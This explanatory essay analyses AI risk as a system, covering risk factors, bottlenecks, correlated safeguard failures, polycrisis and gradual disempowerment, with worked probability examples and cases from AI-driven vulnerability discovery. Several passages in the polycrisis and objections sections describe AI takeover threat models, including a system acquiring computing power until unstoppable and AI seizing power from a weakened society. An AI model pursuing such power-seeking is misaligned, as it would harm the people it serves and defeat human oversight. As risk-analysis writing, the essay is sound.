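# Analysing AI risk as a system: interacting risk factors, bottlenecks, leverage points and feedback

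## What does it mean to analyse AI risk as a system?

Analysing AI risk as a system means studying how an AI model's abilities combine with the conditions around it to produce harm. Those conditions include who can use the model, which rules bind its developer, and how well a society copes when something goes wrong. The approach draws on nuclear engineering, the sociology of accidents and the study of feedback, and writers on AI policy took it up around 2019. Some supporters also hold that the step which limits a harm, or the place where a small change affects the rest of the system, matters more than any individual ability of a model. The approach can be sound even if this much stronger claim is false.

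### One model in two worlds

An AI model that finds security flaws in software can make computers safer or help criminals break into them, depending on who can use it and how quickly the flaws are repaired. Suppose the developer gives access only to organisations that maintain important software, and they repair the flaws within days. The model then makes computers safer, because defenders close the flaws before criminals learn of them. If anyone can use the same model and repairs take months, a criminal group can run it on a hospital's software and find a way in that stays open until the next year. The model gets identical scores on every test in both cases. A better model would probably widen the difference in safety between them.

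Parts of both worlds existed in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and in June it added about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some partners repaired flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Repair was slower in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had repaired 75.

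Anthropic cautioned against reading too much into that ratio, because many reports were recent and its count probably missed repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. It also conceded that the maintainers had more work than they could handle. Later figures support the more pessimistic reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November, 217 of them marked "fixed". Even if the ledger misses many repairs, open-source projects had something like the guarded world's access and the open world's pace of repair.

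The two imagined worlds can be compared on four groups of factors. *Capabilities* are what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, as measured by tests, and they are the same in both worlds. *Access* covers who can use a capability and which tools, data and networks the AI system can reach. A model that can only read code is less dangerous than the same model with a live connection to the hospital's network. *Governance* means the rules, company policies, oversight and enforcement that constrain how people build and use AI, including the software industry's convention of keeping a newly found flaw private for 90 days. *Society* matters mainly through its resilience, which is its capacity to withstand, respond to and recover from harm. For the hospital, resilience might depend on whether it keeps spare copies of its records. These groups can overlap, as when Anthropic's choice of partners,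 an act of governance, also set the level of access.

Risk analysts also distinguish between hazard, exposure, vulnerability and harm. A hazard is anything that could do damage, here the model's ability to find usable flaws. Exposure is what the hazard can reach, here the hospitals that run the flawed program on machines connected to the internet. Vulnerability is how easily an attack would damage an exposed hospital, though software engineers use the same word for the flaw itself. Harm is the damage, such as a week of cancelled operations. A causal pathway is the sequence of steps from the hazard to the harm, and a defender can interrupt it at any step. For example, a hospital can avoid exposure to this flaw by running different software, or it can install the repair so that attacks still arrive but fail.

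### Risk factors, bottlenecks, leverage points and loops

Slow repair does harm only by making other harms more likely or worse. The philosopher Toby Ord called such a condition a risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential. His main example is war between great powers. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he measured a risk factor by how much the total risk would fall without it. He estimated that if great powers were certain not to fight one another this century, the total risk would fall by about a tenth. Since he put the total at one in six, that is a reduction of about one in sixty, or between one and two percentage points. These are one philosopher's rough judgements, but the method is more useful than the numbers because it puts a background condition on the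 same scale as a direct threat. Ord thought the risk from asteroids was far lower than 1% over a century, so on his figures preventing a great-power war would do much more for survival than deflecting asteroids.

Ord called the idea dangerous as well as useful. Many good things, such as better education, probably lower the risk of catastrophe a little (he called these security factors), so people can relabel work they already wanted to do as risk reduction. A factor deserves attention if it has a large effect on the risk and someone can change it.

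A bottleneck is the step or resource that currently limits a whole process, so that improving other steps gains little. In computer security that step used to be finding flaws, but Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had become checking, reporting and repairing them. Checking takes skilled people because many findings are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the reports he received from Anthropic and judged that 19 described no security flaw, Infosecurity Magazine reported. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes an experiment in which GitHub and Microsoft checked findings and prepared repairs before contacting maintainers. Their system produced 9,791 possible problems in six open-source projects, the maintainers received 99 reports with suggested repairs, and by 15 November they had fixed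 55, according to the Czech news portal Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Six projects are limited evidence, but more unchecked findings would hardly have helped those maintainers.

Attackers face bottlenecks too, and these protect everyone else. If many criminals can find a security flaw but few can use it to break in, a model that supplies the missing skill adds far more danger than you would expect from its average test score.

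A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change produces a large change in the system's behaviour. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026), drawing on a report by IBM and Red Hat, explains that after a maintainer repairs a program's code, each organisation that uses the program must still work out which of its machines run it, test the new version and install it. According to one study in that report, organisations needed 358 days to deal with half of the flaws in outside components. A program's developer can shorten that delay for every user by changing one setting so that the program updates automatically by default. Paying for another maintainer may widen the bottleneck, but the gain is likely to be closer to proportional to the money spent.

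Causes can also form feedback loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same change. For example, when exhausted maintainers give up, the rest inherit their work and tire faster, and more of them give up. In a balancing loop, a change provokes a response that reduces it, as when a room warms up and the thermostat cuts the heating. Several maintainers responded to a flood of reports by asking Anthropic to slow them, which is also a balancing loop. The curl project accepted no security reports during July 2026 and reopened on 3 August, according to Centrum.cz. This steadied the workload but did not fix the flaws still in the code, so a balancing loop can hold one quantity steady without improving safety.

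### Where the approach comes from

Nuclear engineers supplied the first tools. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex machine. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards, through AND and OR gates, to the failures that could cause it. In the hospital example, a break-in requires a flaw in the program AND an attacker able to use it AND a machine without the repair. If the chances of these are 50%, 20% and 40%, and they are independent, the chance of a break-in is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a loss of cooling water in a reactor, and works forwards, branching at each safeguard into the case where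 it works and the case where it fails. Both methods depend on the analyst's list of possible failures and miss any that it leaves out.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that anyone could complete such a list for certain technologies. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, describes systems whose parts interact in ways their designers did not foresee. Some of these systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that steps follow one another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to intervene. Small failures that would be harmless on their own can then combine into a disaster. Adding a safety device may even raise the danger, because the device can also interact with the other parts.

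In the 1950s, Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system dynamics, a method for calculating the effects of feedback. It describes a system as stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which fill or drain them. The unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger are a stock. Between September and November 2026, Garrity counted 4,613 new entries, 1,668 of them duplicates, and 15 flaws newly marked as fixed. Feedback occurs when the size of the stock changes a flow, for instance when a long backlog drives maintainers away and slows repair. Donella Meadows, who learned the method in Forrester's group and became lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), later ranked the places where people can intervene in such systems.

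The idea of structural risk was the turning point in AI policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting dangers into misuse, where a person acts unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, but they argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one person behaved differently. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. They also cited the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one disputed reading of history, this helped to bring on the war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

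AI and the structure of a situation affect each other. AI might change the structure. For example, if it let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state could fear losing its ability to strike back and so escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI were used in the fighting. Structure also shapes AI. After one of Uber's self-driving cars caused a death in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

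The Uber case also shows why structural risk works badly as a third category beside misuse and accident, since the crash was an accident with structural causes. It makes more sense to ask how far incentives contributed to a given danger than what share of all danger is "structural". The word also suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, a drawback that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Somebody at Uber did decide to switch off the brake, and explaining the pressure they were under does not settle whether they should have.

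In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside looked beyond incentives and treated AI safety as a whole as a complex system, meaning that its many parts interact to produce behaviour that studying them separately would not reveal. They advised working on factors that contribute to catastrophes rather than searching for a single root cause. These factors include competitive pressure, the size of safety teams and above all safety culture, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson considers the most important factor to fix. They compared such factors to smoking, because avoiding it clearly prevents cancers even though a doctor cannot always blame it for a particular patient's cancer.

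The comparison makes their case look somewhat stronger than it is. Researchers established the link with smoking by observing large numbers of smokers, but there won't be large numbers of AI catastrophes to observe. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged this and relied on factors that had mattered in other dangerous industries. That is a reasonable substitute, though it's unclear how well the lessons transfer. They also criticised the practice of breaking a system into parts too harshly. Epidemiologists do this routinely, then reconnect the parts with equations that allow for feedback.

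### What the approach claims

By 2026 the central idea had reached mainstream assessments. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the second International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, linked the social impact of a given level of capability to where people deploy AI systems, how they use them and how others respond. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 specialists, made the point more bluntly: "Model capabilities should be viewed as risk sources, not risks in themselves."

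Capabilities still matter. Without the model that finds flaws, the contrast between the guarded and the open world would largely disappear. Capabilities also affect the other factors. In three weeks, Anthropic's customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, largely in code they controlled, so AI can also ease the repair bottleneck it created. It can weaken safeguards too. In May 2026 Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, after which one developer's access restrictions would protect little. The approach rests only on the claim that a capability's effect depends on the state of the other factors, so a test score supports a judgement about risk only alongside an account of them. The strength of this dependence has to be established from evidence, and it may differ between a cyberattack and a pandemic.

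## Why not assess each risk separately and add up the results?

Adding up separate estimates works when the risks are unrelated but can be badly misleading when they are not. One condition can make several safeguards fail together. One harm can weaken a society's response to another, and small harms can build up until a shock breaks a society that would once have survived it. All three are plausible for AI. Simple arithmetic shows how much a shared cause can matter, but the case for harms that compound or accumulate rests mostly on argument and historical analogy.

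### A survey of 24 separate risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) assesses 24 AI risks one at a time, ranging from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each specialist rated only the risks they knew about, by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm for the five years to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things without a price, such as democracy.

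If companies and governments carried on as they were, the specialists on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. When they assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their average estimates stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. The estimate for competitive dynamics, meaning a race among developers or states, fell from about 17% to 7%.

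These estimates are opinions and may well be too high. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and earlier research found that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes higher chances than skilled forecasters do. The financial threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The comparison between the two scenarios is rough, because the specialists may have imagined quite different policies.

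Even if every estimate were accurate, nobody could work out the total risk from them alone. Eighteen risks at 10% each add up to 180%, which cannot be a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same disaster accounted for all of them, the chance could be as low as the largest single estimate, 21.5%. The survey results are consistent with both figures. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about it and the outcomes are probably correlated.

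Adding up the risks would almost certainly count some harms twice. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Competitive dynamics are listed separately, although much of the damage from a race comes from pressure on developers to release unsafe systems. That makes a race closer to what Ord called a risk factor, and adding it to the disasters it helps to cause would count some of the same deaths twice. The ranking is still useful for deciding what to study first.

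### When one cause disables several safeguards

Suppose an AI company relies on an internal test team and an outside reviewer to keep it from releasing a dangerous model. Each misses the danger 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a rival is about to launch and the company cuts both checks short. Under this competitive pressure, each safeguard fails with probability 0.8. Each still fails 10% of the time overall, so its failure rate without the pressure, q, must be lower than 10%:

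0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.063

If the two safeguards fail independently of each other within each situation, the chance that both fail is:

0.05 × 0.8² + 0.95 × 0.063² ≈ 0.032 + 0.004 ≈ 3.6%

An auditor who measured each safeguard separately would find the same 10% failure rate as before, and would underestimate the chance of both failing together by a factor of more than three. The pressure is present in only 5% of cases, but those cases account for about 90% of the double failures.

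Shared pressure on safeguards also changes which remedy works best. If failures were independent, adding a third safeguard with the same failure rate would cut the chance of total failure from 1% to 0.1%. If the same pressure weakens all three, adding the third cuts the chance only from 3.6% to 2.6%. Removing the pressure would cut it to 0.4% with just two safeguards.

A shared cause doesn't distort every calculation. The company should expect an average of 0.2 safeguard failures per release with or without the pressure, because averages add up whether or not events are related. The chance that at least one safeguard fails is lower with the pressure, at 16.4% instead of 19%, because the failures bunch together. Adding is therefore a safe way to estimate the average total harm from several risks, provided that the harms don't worsen one another. But multiplying separate failure rates is unsafe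 when one safeguard is relied on to catch what another misses. A similar problem arises in computer models of risk when their uncertain inputs vary together.

The 80% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If each safeguard failed only 40% of the time under pressure, the chance of both failing would be about 1.5%. Outsiders would struggle to measure the real figure at an AI company, since they would need to know how often its safeguards failed and what pressure the company was under each time.

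There are still reasons to expect shared causes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on three technological disasters to argue that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure. On this view, safety teams, model evaluations and company policies offer less protection than they appear to, because the same organisational dynamics affect all of them. The three cases are better evidence that this drift can happen than of how often it does, because they don't show how many organisations came under similar pressure and avoided disaster.

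Governments and companies can also weaken together. The specialists in the Delphi study assigned most responsibility for AI risks to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues point out that in a race, a developer that takes precautions is at a disadvantage and has a reason to press governments for weaker rules. Regulators are therefore likely to be weakest when developers are also taking fewer precautions and the public needs regulation most.

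### When one harm weakens the response to another

A shared cause can make two harms coincide even if neither affects the other. Harms can also make each other worse. For example, a cyberattack on hospitals might cause 10 units of harm, and an epidemic might cause 10 units if the hospitals' computers are working and 25 if they aren't. Separate assessments would add up to 20, but the two events together would cause 35. The extra 15 comes from the combination, so assessing the events one at a time would miss it.

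Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explores whether AI could destroy humanity's long-term potential (an existential catastrophe) through a polycrisis. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. His model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, interactions among them will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. He argues that each claim is plausible enough to investigate, but says he hasn't shown that such a catastrophe is more likely than not.

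The claim about distinct harms is the easiest to defend. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. He finished the paper in February 2025 and described the hacking abilities of language models as rudimentary, but by April 2026 the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview had made that description out of date.

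The argument depends mostly on the claim that the harms interact. Bales looked for harms that reduce a society's capacity to deal with problems of any kind, rather than working through the harms in pairs. Unemployment and inequality could do this by causing unrest, as people who feel shut out of the elite try to overthrow it and draw support from others who have lost out. Repeated attacks could use up money, staff and attention, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could avoid public problems by paying for private hospitals and gated communities, which would give the people most able to fix those problems less reason to do so. Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problems are.

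Some of these effects could form a reinforcing loop. For example, disinformation might make institutions work badly, which raises unemployment, which leaves people alienated and more likely to believe disinformation. The danger is greatest if the harm added in each cycle shrinks slowly or not at all.

Bales assumes that, over the coming decades, no single actor dominates the world, change stays slow enough for people with AI tools to keep up, and nobody builds an AI agent with limitless ambitions. These assumptions rule out the familiar story of a sudden AI takeover at the start, although later events could make them false. He describes three ways the crisis could then become existential. A small group could gain lasting control, people could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody can steer the outcome, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to resist.

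The main gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how large the effects would be. Covid shows that a large shock can exhaust a health service, but it doesn't show that harms from AI would be large or frequent enough to exhaust a whole society. Bales also leaves out most of AI's benefits because he wants to examine the worst scenarios. He compares this to NASA looking for ways a space mission could fail. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it cannot show how likely they are.

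### When small harms build up

A society could also weaken so slowly that no single event looks like a crisis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, smaller disruptions wear down the economy, politics and public trust until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

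Suppose an electricity system can absorb a shock of up to 20 units. Each year, minor disruptions use up 3 units of this margin and repairs restore 2. After 15 years the margin has shrunk to 5, and a shock of 6, which the system could easily have absorbed at the start, makes it fail. If repairs restored 3 units a year instead, the margin would never shrink. A long list of disruptions is therefore weak evidence that damage is accumulating, unless there is also evidence that damage outpaces repair.

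Kasirzadeh illustrates her idea with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", named after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic upheaval, and violations of rights. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people struggle to tell real documents from fakes. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments fail to coordinate and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

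The story is easy to follow, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation. Blackouts across three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it's hard to tell how much the years of erosion contributed to the collapse. A shock that the world of 2025 would clearly have survived would make a better illustration.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This connectedness explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the Covid shock, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and money.

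Researchers who study global catastrophes call it amplification when a shock grows far beyond its direct damage. In March 2021, for example, a container ship, the Ever Given, ran aground in the Suez Canal and disrupted trade worth billions of dollars. These researchers also describe latent risk, which comes from present conditions but does harm only once a society is already in trouble. If AI ran a power grid for twenty years and nobody remembered how to run it by hand, the lost skill would matter only when the AI failed. An assessor who assumed the grid would still have today's staff and skills would miss this risk.

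Reinforcing loops could drive the erosion. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) divides structural risk into causes in society, causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops between the two. He admits that this division is something of a "chicken-and-egg problem", since each kind of cause sets off others. His main example is the race to develop AI. Companies release systems early to stay ahead of competitors, and governments that see AI as a national security matter invest more, which intensifies the commercial race. Rival states then respond to one another. According to Kilian, US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips created a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own.

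He also describes a less visible loop in intelligence agencies. Analysts have far more data than they can read, so they let an AI system pick out what looks important. Their conclusions go back into the system, which then favours similar material, and over time the analysts may consider fewer possibilities. There is more evidence for the race loop, because outsiders can see investments and release dates. Kilian's account of the analysts is a forecast about a use of AI he expected in the near future.

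In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that wouldn't have to end in a crash. Economies, cultures and states currently depend on human work and thought. People keep some control over them through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions that need people have reasons to serve them. For instance, a government that relies on taxes from workers benefits from keeping them healthy and educated, and would have less reason to do so if most of its revenue came from data centres. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence could weaken.

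The group's related paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argues that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. If so, tests of individual models would give little warning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible pathway, in which AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, puts people out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Much of the protection would then have to come late in the sequence, from how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their incomes.

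It is uncertain whether people who lose economic importance would also lose political power. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably helped by the strong institutions it already had. This suggests the outcome would depend on how strong a country's institutions were before AI displaced its workers, which is a reason to study displacement and institutional strength together.

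### Objections

AI might take over suddenly without any interaction among social harms. In Kasirzadeh's decisive case, a superintelligent system with a misguided goal acquires computing power, uses it to become more capable and then acquires more, until nothing can stop it. If most of the danger comes from this kind of takeover, safety researchers should spend much less time on unemployment and disinformation. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem, but warns that things could also go wrong earlier, faster and more dramatically.

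Bales answers that an AI takeover is more plausible in a society already in polycrisis. AI systems that run much of the economy need less ability to seize the rest, and a society in disarray is slower to recognise the threat and agree on a response. According to one explanation he mentions, the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America because power in the south was concentrated and so easier to capture in a single strike.

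This answer works for AI systems of moderate ability. It applies much less to a system so capable that it would defeat even a healthy society, because the argument from accumulation is then mostly irrelevant. The common-cause argument still applies, because competitive pressure can weaken several checks before anyone switches the system on.

Interactions can also protect people. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms. AI that finds security flaws can help defenders, as it helped Mozilla. Even a harmful episode can contain a balancing loop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another and sent US share prices plunging. But US regulators later found that prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading of one important futures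 contract.

The same connection can both reduce and increase risk. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems, imagine 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them together, each ladder is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Connections between banks or countries may work similarly, preventing many small failures but occasionally causing an enormous one. Adding up separate assessments ignores both the protective and the harmful effects of connections, so it can overstate a risk as well as understate it.

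Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, gave a better defence of studying the parts alone. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly while the parts interact only weakly with one another. One of his examples is a building whose rooms are well insulated from one another and divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures soon even out within a room but take much longer to do so across the building.

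Suppose that every hour, half of any temperature difference within a room disappears, but only 1% of any difference between rooms does. After six hours, less than 2% of the difference within a room remains, compared with 94% of the difference between rooms. Someone who wants to predict how temperatures within one room will even out this afternoon can largely ignore the rest of the building. But after five days, only 30% of the difference between rooms remains, so a forecast for next week has to include the other rooms.

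The length of the forecast matters for AI too. An assessor can study whether a model helps someone make a virus this year without also modelling the job market. Over twenty years, changes in employment could affect tax revenue, hospital funding and trust in health officials, which could in turn change how much damage an epidemic does. Some connections act much faster. A cyberattack, for example, can disrupt a hospital within a day. AI may also create new connections. If banks, hospitals and ministries all rely on the same model, a single flaw in it could affect them all at once.

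Parts that interact weakly don't necessarily fail independently. The test team and the outside reviewer in the earlier example never influence each other, yet they fail together because both respond to the same pressure. Simon's idea justifies studying each of them alone, but the analyst still has to account for that pressure before multiplying their failure rates.

A sceptic could also fairly object that "polycrisis", when used loosely, is just a new word for several bad things happening at once and adds no mechanism. Bales does propose mechanisms, and researchers could test some of them, for instance by checking whether towns that have suffered several disasters respond worse to the next. But he doesn't estimate how strong these mechanisms are, and without an estimate nobody can say whether the total harm would be slightly or vastly greater than the sum of the separate harms.

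The complaint is stronger against long scenarios in which each event simply leads to the next. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that accumulation may be too complex to track or predict by arguing that the complexity is an advantage, because it directs attention to thresholds and early warning signs. That is a reason to look for such signs, but it doesn't show that anyone can find them. She acknowledges that researchers still need to develop models of the shifting feedback and check them against historical data and experiments.

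*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit's group. It identifies a shared assumption, whether stated or not, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This is hard to reconcile with the imagined 2040, because blackouts, market crashes and wars would deprive AI developers of electricity and money. A collapse might therefore slow the technology that helped to cause it. This balancing loop could stop the decline or start too late to help, depending on how quickly each process runs, which the scenario does not specify.

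## How does a bottleneck limit risk, and how is one found?

How far a bottleneck limits a risk depends on how the steps of a causal pathway fit together. If every step must succeed, the probabilities multiply, and making the least likely step more likely can raise the risk most. If a process runs only as fast as its slowest part, speeding up any other part doesn't speed up the process. If there are several ways to cause a harm, people may respond to the easiest being blocked by switching to the next easiest. Engineers have good methods for finding the limiting step in a machine, but these only partly apply to AI, because people and AI systems can skip steps or find routes that nobody listed.

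### When every step must succeed

Suppose an attacker has to choose a target, raise money, buy equipment, build a device and make it work. The chances of managing these steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones went well, are 90%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 2%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0065, or 0.65%

| Step | Chance of success | Total if AI help makes the step certain | Total if a defender halves the step |
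|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | 90% | 0.72% | 0.32% |
| Raise money | 90% | 0.72% | 0.32% |
| Buy equipment | 80% | 0.81% | 0.32% |
| Build the device | 50% | 1.3% | 0.32% |
| Make it work | 2% | 32.4% | 0.32% |

Making the fourth step certain doubles the total, while making the last step certain multiplies it by 50. In general, making a step with probability *p* certain multiplies the total by 1/*p*, so the bottleneck in a chain like this is its least likely step.

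The same arithmetic shows how misleading an average test score can be. If one AI model makes the first four steps certain to succeed but doesn't help with the fifth, the attacker's average success rate per step rises from 62% to 80%, and the chance of a completed attack rises to 2%. If a second model helps only with the fifth step, raising its success rate from 2% to 20%, the average rises to just 66%, but the chance of a completed attack rises to 6.5%, more than three times as high as with the first model.

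AI may not be able to raise a step's probability much just because it is low, though. If the device usually fails because of bad weather, advice from a model might raise the last step's probability from 2% to 3%, which increases the total probability by half. The same model might raise the fourth step's from 50% to 90%, which increases the total by 80%. So an analyst needs to estimate how much AI could change each step's probability, as well as what that probability is now.

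The last column of the table has the same value in every row because halving any step halves the total, whether or not that step is the bottleneck. So although the bottleneck is where AI help could add the most danger, it isn't necessarily where a defender can reduce risk with the fewest resources. That depends on the resources needed to halve each step.

A total chance of 0.65% per attempt may also sound more reassuring than it should. If 100 attackers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48%. Halving the chance per attempt halves the expected number of successful attacks, but lowers the chance of at least one success only to 28%.

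### The same chain from the defender's side

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies this arithmetic to threats to all of humanity. It describes three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The paper gives the probability of extinction as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a threat gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience.

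Suppose the three chances are 10%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to a total risk of 0.1%. Cutting the first by five percentage points halves the total, cutting the second by the same amount reduces it by a quarter, and cutting the third removes the risk. Because the same change in percentage points can have different effects, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing relative changes by asking which probability a defender could halve the most times.

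They expect a probability close to 100% to be especially hard to halve. For example, the damage from a large asteroid would almost certainly be global, and little that anyone did after the impact would prevent this. Money would do more good spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand or on securing food supplies. Where every layer has a decent chance of stopping a threat, they recommend spending on all three, because the first improvements to each tend to be the cheapest. This advice assumes a fairly large budget, since a small one might run out while the best layer was still the best place to spend it.

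The rule of thumb about high probabilities is reasonable, but it has exceptions. An attacker may have an 80% chance of buying equipment only because no seller asks for identification, and a rule requiring it might halve that figure. The 2% step could be low because governments have already spent decades making it hard, in which case further progress may be expensive. A defender with new money could sensibly spend it on regulating equipment sales rather than on the bottleneck.

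The bottleneck still needs guarding. If a leaked manual or a new AI model made the last step certain, the risk would grow fifty-fold, and the defender would have to halve the probabilities of the other steps between five and six times in total to compensate. The bottleneck matters much more for deciding which existing protection to keep than for deciding where to add protection.

### Slow stages and alternative routes

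Some processes depend more on speed or quantity than on chance. Suppose an open-source project receives 1,000 reports of security flaws a week, all of them correct, and its volunteers can check 100 and repair 20. The project will repair 20 flaws a week, even if an AI model doubles the number of reports or the speed of checking. If AI helped the volunteers so that they could repair 150 a week, they would repair only 100, because checking would then be the slowest stage.

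This is a stricter kind of bottleneck than the one in the attacker's chain, where perfecting the fourth step still doubled the total. It is also easier to spot, since work piles up in front of the slowest stage. Attacks produce no similar pile-up, and people who give up rarely report which step they failed at, so analysts have to estimate the probabilities from experiments and past cases.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about AI that helps with AI research. Saving effort at one stage may not shorten the whole cycle, because an experiment may still have to wait for scarce computing power and a promising proposal may still fail its tests. When stages follow one another and their times add up, Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit on how much speeding up one stage can shorten the whole cycle.

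Alternative routes also affect how much risk a defender removes by closing one. Suppose an attacker can choose among three routes with chances of success of 0.65%, 0.5% and 0.1%, and has time to try only one. Closing the best route completely lowers the attacker's chance to 0.5%, which removes less than a quarter of the risk. If the attacker could try all three independently, the chance of at least one success would be about 1.25%, and closing the best route would cut it to about 0.6%.

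Some attackers will give up rather than switch, since the next route may call for skills they lack. But a defender who counts the closed route's whole 0.65% as a gain is assuming that everyone gives up, which is the most favourable case. A step that all three routes share is a better target. Halving the chance that attackers complete it halves their chance of success on every route, so they gain nothing by switching.

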